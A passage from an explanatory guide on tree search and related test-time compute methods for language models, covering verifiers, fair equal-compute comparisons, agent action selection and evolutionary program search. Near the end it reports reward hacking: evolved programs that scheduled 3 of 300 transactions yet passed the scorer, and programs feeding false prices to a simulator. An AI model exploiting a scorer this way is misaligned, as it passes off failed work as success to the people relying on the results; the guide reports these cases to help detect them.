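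The most dependable remedy is a separate test that the search never uses. In the 17% example, a second verifier that also passes 5% of wrong answers, independently of the first, would raise the share of accepted answers that are right to 80%. If it passed half of the wrong answers that the first had accepted, the share would reach only 29%. A programmer can keep some of the tests hidden during the search, and a researcher can have experts review the final candidates without seeing their scores. The separate test loses its value if the user keeps changing the search until the results pass.

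If the final check takes a lot of time or compute, a lighter scorer can be used to choose which answers to check first. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) relates the scorer to the final check by the probability that an answer with a given score passes. Suppose 40% of answers scored above 0.9 pass, and 5% of those scored near 0.5. Finding one that passes then takes an average of 2.5 checks in the first group and 20 in the second.

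Checking a few dozen answers at each score level also exposes over-optimisation. If the highest-scoring answers pass less often than those just below them, the search has found something that the scorer overrates. This check is worth repeating whenever the search budget grows, because a scorer that works well when choosing among 10 answers can fail among 1,000.

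## Checking whether tree search beats simpler uses of the same compute

Many reports of large gains from tree search compare it with a single answer rather than with many independent answers generated using the same number of tokens. Wei and colleagues' survey of the field found that MCTS methods routinely report gains of 10–40% in mathematics and programming over greedy decoding, which writes one answer by always taking the most probable token. A method that uses fifty times as much compute should beat one greedy answer, so these gains don't show whether tree search uses that compute better than simpler methods would.

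### A fair test

A fair comparison changes only how the program spends its compute, so both methods should use the same model and scorer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating the model, prompt, sampling settings, search rule, scorer, budget and stopping rule as one system, because each can affect the result.

A comparison at equal compute should count every token the search uses, including those in abandoned branches and those the scorer reads. Suppose a search generates 8,000 tokens and a scorer the same size as the generator reads 12,000, for a total of 20,000. If a complete answer takes 500 tokens and the scorer reads it once, best-of-N can generate and score 20 answers with that total. Majority voting needs no scorer, so it can generate 40. Counting only the tokens the search generated would limit each method to 16 answers.

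If the scorer and the model differ in size, multiplying each one's token count by its parameter count makes their computation comparable. Reading is usually faster and cheaper per token than writing, so it is still worth reporting tokens read and tokens written separately. Wei and colleagues propose a standard report with four entries: the model's computation, the scorer's computation, the resources used by other checks, and the elapsed time.

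Elapsed time matters when someone is waiting. With enough processors, a program can write 40 independent answers in about the time the slowest one takes, whereas a tree search can run only partly in parallel.

The simpler alternatives include best-of-N, majority voting, beam search, and one longer chain of reasoning in which the model keeps working on a single answer. They should be tuned as carefully as the search, and all the tuning should use problems that are not in the final comparison. When Herr and colleagues ran MCTS with GPT-4o on small Sudokus, it solved all of them with an exploration constant of 0.5, 2% with 1.0, and none with 2.5. The effect was smaller on the hardest version of Countdown, where MCTS solved 33%, 33% and 24% with the same three constants. With o3-mini, a stronger model, MCTS solved only 91% of the Sudokus at 0.5, so a constant tuned for one model may not suit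 another.

Comparing methods at a single compute budget is not enough either, because their ranking can change as the budget grows. Hariri and colleagues point out that accuracy does not necessarily increase with the budget.

The number of test problems limits how small a difference the test can detect. Suppose two equally good methods disagree on 50 of 500 problems. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is then √50/500, or 1.4 percentage points, so a lead of 3 points is fairly convincing and a lead of 1 point is not. With 30 problems and 6 disagreements, the standard error is 8 points. Sampling is random, so each method also needs several runs.

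Finally, the test should score only the answer the program would return, rather than count a problem as solved whenever any of 40 answers is right.

### Larger budgets in mathematics

Ugadiarov and colleagues tested how tree search performs as its compute budget grows. They used Llama2-7B, an old and small model, and fine-tuned it separately for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the Game of 24. Each action was one line of text, and a trained value network scored unfinished answers. They compared AlphaZero's search, which uses PUCT, with a version that uses Gumbel sampling and sequential halving at the root. They increased the budget by running more iterations and also by making the trees wider and deeper.

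| Task and search | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: tokens used | 500–2,000 | 6,000–8,000 | 16,000–18,000 |
| GSM8K: AlphaZero's search | 56.0% | 56.7% | 53.6% |
| GSM8K: Gumbel search | 55.1% | 57.9% | 58.4% |
| Game of 24: tokens used | 200–2,000 | 2,000–4,000 | 4,000–6,000 |
| Game of 24: AlphaZero's search | 74.4% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Game of 24: Gumbel search | 71.6% | 83.4% | 85.3% |

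AlphaZero's search got worse on GSM8K at the largest budget. Ugadiarov and colleagues examined its failures and found that a few actions had received most of the visits. The search favoured the most-visited action at the root over rarely visited ones that may have been better. In a separate test with 50 iterations, the Gumbel version scored 60.1%. Putting PUCT back at the root lowered this by 4.7 points, while removing the Gumbel noise lowered it by 1.7, so most of the gain came from sequential halving.

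The Gumbel search avoids the decline but improves little with the extra tokens. The last increase in budget raised its GSM8K accuracy from 57.9% to 58.4%, a gain smaller than the spread of about one point between different settings of the same search. The best small-budget setting of AlphaZero's search reached 58.8% with at most 2,000 tokens, which is higher than the Gumbel average at eight times the token budget. That score is partly luck because it is the best of several settings, but the comparison suggests that tuning a small search helped about as much as using a large one.

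Best-of-32, which used the value network to choose among 32 complete answers, scored 53.4% on GSM8K with about 3,500 tokens. Both searches scored higher with fewer tokens. The large search budgets have no fair baseline, because Ugadiarov and colleagues ran best-of-N only at N = 32. An answer took about 110 tokens, so the largest budget would have been enough for roughly 155 answers. They also did not test majority voting.

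The evidence for tree search is stronger on the Game of 24. Best-of-32 scored 54.1% with about 2,500 tokens, some 30 points behind the tree searches, which used a similar number of tokens. One wrong operation can make 24 unreachable, so dropping bad partial solutions early probably helps. But part of the lead may come from how finished answers were scored, since the tree searches received the task's own reward while best-of-32 relied on the value network.

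A budget can also be too small for MCTS to finish even one answer. Mahila, Maurya and colleagues (*Beyond Fixed Budgets*, 2026) compared two tree searches, DPTS and SSDP, on GSM8K and on 500 competition problems (MATH-500). DPTS is a form of MCTS, while SSDP merges similar branches and permanently discards the ones it merges into others. The table shows how often each produced at least one finished answer, right or wrong, on MATH-500 with Llama-3.1-8B.

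| Token limit | 3,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPTS (MCTS) | 26.0% | 46.6% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| SSDP (merging) | 67.4% | 76.2% | 81.8% | 82.0% |

At 3,000 tokens, MCTS had no answer for three problems in four. It improved with more tokens. With the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, its accuracy on these problems rose from 23.4% to 45.5% over the same range. SSDP started faster but then stalled because it ran out of branches, using about 2,000 tokens whatever its limit. On GSM8K with the smaller model, it ran out of branches on 1,308 of 1,319 problems, and accuracy stayed around 24%.

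Mahila and colleagues did not test best-of-N, voting or a single chain of reasoning, though a simple baseline would have been informative. With Llama-3.1-8B, SSDP solved 57% of GSM8K problems. Huang and colleagues ran a different pruned search, LiteSearch, with the instruction-tuned version of that model, and it solved 80% with about 700 tokens. Prompts and settings may differ between the two papers, but SSDP's low score probably reflects its settings more than the difficulty of the problems. The program also checked token limits only after each round of expansion, so MCTS used about 4,000 tokens despite a limit of 3,000.

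Huang and colleagues ran MCTS and beam search with the same models and the same process reward model, and recorded tokens and time per problem.

| Model and task | Beam search | MCTS |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 91.3%, 2,840 tokens, 50 s | 92.0%, 8,940 tokens, 124 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 59.3%, 8,130 tokens, 151 s | 63.0%, 17,630 tokens, 256 s |
| Qwen3-32B, MATH-500 | 86.3%, 10,070 tokens, 306 s | 84.0%, 27,810 tokens, 644 s |
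| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 33.3%, 35,680 tokens, 1,165 s | 16.0%, 66,160 tokens, 1,537 s |

MCTS used two to three times as many tokens in every row. With the weaker model it gained up to 4 points, but nobody knows whether a wider beam using the same number of tokens would have gained as much. With the stronger model it scored lower despite the extra tokens. The last row covers only 30 competition problems, so the size of that gap is very uncertain.

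A better search could avoid much of the extra compute. With Qwen3-32B's own confidence as the reward, MCTS used 134,000 tokens per problem on MATH-500. Huang and colleagues reduced this to 14,000 by keeping and expanding fewer candidates wherever the sampled steps were nearly identical. Accuracy rose by one point, and the time fell from about 50 minutes to under six. A fair test should optimize the tree search in this way too.

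### Agents

Comparisons are harder when a single evaluation takes a lot of compute. *Agent-UCT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used tree search to design workflows for answering HotpotQA questions. A workflow is a fixed series of steps, such as rewriting the question, retrieving passages and reranking them. The paper's rules allowed 61,344 combinations. The program scored a workflow by running it on 150 training questions. Each method could use 32 million weighted tokens (tokens multiplied by the model's size in billions of parameters). The program then tried up to five of the best workflows on 300 validation questions and tested the winner on another 300.

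The table gives the test F1 and its standard deviation over five runs. F1 here measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct answer.

| How the program chose workflows to evaluate | Test F1 |
|---|---|
| UCT with a deduction for expected cost | 69.57 ± 0.28 |
| Tree search with random selection | 68.80 ± 0.87 |
| UCT | 68.01 ± 1.12 |
| Complete workflows at random | 67.18 ± 1.59 |

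Fifty random workflows averaged 60.6, so evaluating random workflows and keeping the best one gained 6.6 points over the average. UCT added less than one more point, which is within the variation between runs. A tree search that selected its branches at random scored higher than UCT, though that difference could also be chance.

UCT had very little to learn from because the budget covered only about 18 complete evaluations. Every tree search began with eight of these, which used 12 to 17 million of the 32 million tokens. In all the tree searches, the selection rule made choices only at the root. The version that deducts the compute the next evaluation is expected to use scored higher than UCT in all five runs, but in one run both chose the same workflow, and their scores differed only because the program ran it twice. Li and colleagues had also seen the test questions during development.

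UCT used 59.6 million weighted tokens in total, nearly twice the search budget. The excess came from validation, the evaluation that crossed the limit, and failed calls. Validation took 1,500 runs (five workflows on 300 questions each), compared with about 2,700 during the search.

An agent can also spend extra compute on each action without building a tree. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tests a method in which one model proposes several actions at every turn and a second model selects one. The program carries out only the selected action, so it never has to restore an earlier state. The tests used Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 long command-line tasks, with four attempts at each. The table pools results from two selector models, and its last column gives output tokens relative to the ordinary agent.

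| Proposing model | Actions per turn | Success | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 1 | 47.5% | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 4 | 52.8% | 5.2–5.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 8 | 55.2% | 8.2–8.7 |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 1 | 73.3% | 1 |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 4 | 77.9% | 3.6–3.9 |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 8 | 76.7% | 5.6–6.3 |

Improvements in the agents' behavior make the gains believable. The agents needed 40–50% fewer turns, because the selector tended to choose actions that edited files or ran tests over ones that only inspected something. On a set of harder tasks, the agent repeated failed commands in about 25% of Qwen's attempts, down from 42%.

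It is unclear whether the method is a good use of compute. The token counts leave out everything the selector reads, which at every turn includes the task history and all the proposals. Bhandari and colleagues did not report how well the ordinary agent does with the same number of tokens, for instance by making several complete attempts and choosing one. They give success rates of 82% to 90% for the selectors themselves, so running the selector as the agent would probably beat every row of the table. They describe the method as closer to a thought experiment than a practical approach. It makes most sense where an agent works on a user's own machine, because the user cannot supply several copies of the machine for separate attempts.

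### Search that produces training data

Developers can use tree search during training as well as when a finished model answers a question. They train the model on the search results, as in AlphaGo Zero. The user then gets a better model without running a search for each question.

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried MCTS for its reasoning model R1 and gave it up. According to its January 2025 report on R1, text has far more possible continuations than chess, so the developers limited how far the search could extend each node, but this could leave the model stuck in a local optimum. The search also depended on a value model to guide every step, and a good one is hard to train. DeepSeek reported that MCTS can improve answers when a trained value model is available, but that it could not get repeated rounds of search and training to keep improving the model.

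DeepSeek instead used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which builds no tree. For each problem, GRPO samples a group of complete answers and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25, so before scaling, each right answer gets a credit of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. Every token in an answer gets the same credit.

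A tree can assign credit to steps more precisely. In Zhang and colleagues' version, a step's credit is its value in the tree minus the average reward for the problem. If 60% of the answers that pass through a step are right and the average reward is 0.25, the step gets 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35, even in an answer that later goes wrong.

This advantage has been small in practice. Zhang and colleagues cite DeepSearch, which trains a model on the results of MCTS, as an example of only modest gains over methods like GRPO. They also cite a later comparison in which TreePO, another tree-based method, did about as well as GRPO and its variants.

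In their own experiments, they trained two models with DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, and with several alternatives. The table shows each trained model's average accuracy on five mathematics competitions, first with single answers and then with ordinary MCTS at test time.

| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B, single answers | Qwen2.5-7B, MCTS | Qwen3-4B, single answers | Qwen3-4B, MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
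| DAPO | 21.6% | 27.5% | 52.0% | 59.7% |
| DAPO with an entropy term | 23.9% | 28.1% | 53.4% | 60.3% |
| MCTS | 22.3% | 27.8% | 53.3% | 62.1% |
| MCTS with pseudo-counts | 24.3% | 29.0% | 54.0% | 63.8% |

For single answers, training with ordinary MCTS gained 0.7 and 1.3 points over DAPO on the two models. Adding a term to DAPO that encourages varied reasoning gained at least as much without a tree. Pseudo-counts gave the best results, but they beat the best tree-free method for each model by only 0.3 and 0.2 points. On seven sets of factual questions, ordinary MCTS training gained 0.5 and 1.1 points over DAPO.

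The table's much larger gains from searching during the test, between 4 and 10 points, come from comparing up to 128 iterations with a single answer. The searches also used a kind of vote as the reward, giving a finished answer +1 if it agreed with the most common answer in the tree and −1 if it did not. The obvious baseline is therefore a majority vote among independent answers using the same total number of tokens, but the table doesn't include one. Before reinforcement learning, MCTS lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 30.5% to 27.4%, possibly because a model that is usually wrong often agrees with itself on wrong answers.

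Search has been more useful in training when a program could check the results exactly, as in AlphaProof and the prover of Lample and colleagues.

### Programs scored by running them

Search over text looks most effective when each action rewrites a program and a computer can score the new version by running it. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes a Google system in which a language model rewrites a program, the system scores the result on a scientific benchmark, and a tree search chooses which version to rewrite next. The system produced 40 methods for analysing single-cell data that beat the best human-made methods on a public leaderboard. It also wrote 14 models that forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions better than the combined forecast of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. These comparisons with human methods don't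 show how much the tree search contributed.

Toledo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, compared greedy search, MCTS and evolutionary search in agents that entered past machine-learning competitions from a benchmark called MLE-bench. The choice of search made little difference until the researchers replaced an earlier system's instructions for drafting, debugging and improving programs with better ones. The best combination of search and instructions raised the share of attempts that would have won a medal from 39.6% to 47.7%.

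The agents chose their final program by its score on validation data. Choosing by the hidden test score instead would have raised the medal rate by roughly ten points, so the search had already found better programs that the agents did not choose. For those competitions, a better final choice would have helped about as much as the improvements to the search did.

The most careful comparison at equal compute is of evolutionary search, the method behind AlphaEvolve. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary methods on five tasks with GPT-5-mini, 40 times each. They compared these with independent sampling, in which the model writes every program from the task description alone.

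Researchers usually compare evolution with independent sampling by giving both the same number of programs. But a prompt for evolution contains the program to be changed and some earlier ones, so each new program used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, while an independently sampled program used 4,000 to 6,000. Giving both methods the same number of tokens instead lets sampling make nearly six times as many attempts. The table gives the best score from evolution divided by the best score from sampling, as a range over the three methods.

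| Task | Equal number of programs | Equal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangle problem | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 |
| Planning data broadcasts | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 |
| Packing circles in a square | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 |
| Scheduling database transactions | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 |
| Scheduling work for language models | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Evolution clearly helped only on the Heilbronn problem, which involves placing points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues explain that many small edits can improve a good arrangement. On the other tasks, a fresh program was almost as good as an evolved one. The ratios may understate what evolution can do with a larger budget, because its scores were still rising at the end, while doubling the number of independent samples had almost stopped helping on most tasks.

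On the transaction task, evolution first appeared to be ahead by a factor of 5.06, but the winning program had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions, and the scorer accepted it. When Oved and colleagues counted only programs that scheduled all 300, the factor fell to 1.02. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same trick. A check of this kind missed another exploit in the broadcast task, where programs submitted false prices for the network and the simulator used them.

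### Deciding on a new task

A few days of cheap tests can settle the question for most tasks:

1. Collect 100 or more problems with trustworthy answers, and set half aside for the final comparison.
2. Write about 30 independent answers to each of the others. Measure how often a single answer is right, how often the majority is right, and how often at least one answer is right.
3. If single answers are nearly always right, stop there. If right answers are common among the 30 but the scorer seldom picks them, improve the scorer before building a tree that depends on it.
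4. Check the scorer on unfinished answers. Complete some that it rated highly and some that it rated poorly, several times each, and see whether the first group succeeds more often.
5. Measure the full cost of one iteration, including scoring, and work out how many the budget allows.
6. Compare the search with tuned versions of the simple methods at three or more budgets, each about four times the last. Use the problems set aside in step 1.

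*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* lists a reward model with at least 90% accuracy as a requirement for MCTS.

The threshold in that 2026 survey is only a rough guide. If a scorer has an independent 90% chance of judging each step correctly, it has only a 35% chance of judging ten steps without a mistake. MCTS can recover from some mistakes, and how many depends on the number of iterations.

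Wei and colleagues consider search a poor choice when the scorer is only weakly related to correctness, when the task is short or easy, or when scoring would use most of the compute. In these cases they prefer reranking or a small vote. They suggest spending 20–30% of the compute on scoring.

The better use of compute can also change during a run. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) examines whether the current strategy still improves quality more per token than fresh independent attempts would. If the last 50,000 tokens of a search raised the best verified score by 0.01, and the same number spent on new attempts usually raises it by 0.03, it is better to switch to new attempts.

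Several signs of failure show up in the logs before they show up in the final accuracy:

| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The search score rises while accuracy on checked answers falls | The search exploits the scorer | A smaller budget or a better scorer |
| The budget runs out before any answer is complete | Too few iterations for the depth of the tree | Larger actions, or complete answers first |
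| A larger budget leaves token use unchanged | Pruning has removed every open branch | Weaker pruning |
| Sibling branches are near copies | The model keeps proposing one idea | Fewer children, or more varied prompts |
| One root action takes nearly all visits early on | Early scores decide too much | Sequential halving at the root |
| The top results share an odd shortcut | The test has a loophole | A stricter test, then a new run |
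| Validation scores pull away from test scores | The search has tried too many candidates on the same data | Fresh validation data for the final choice |
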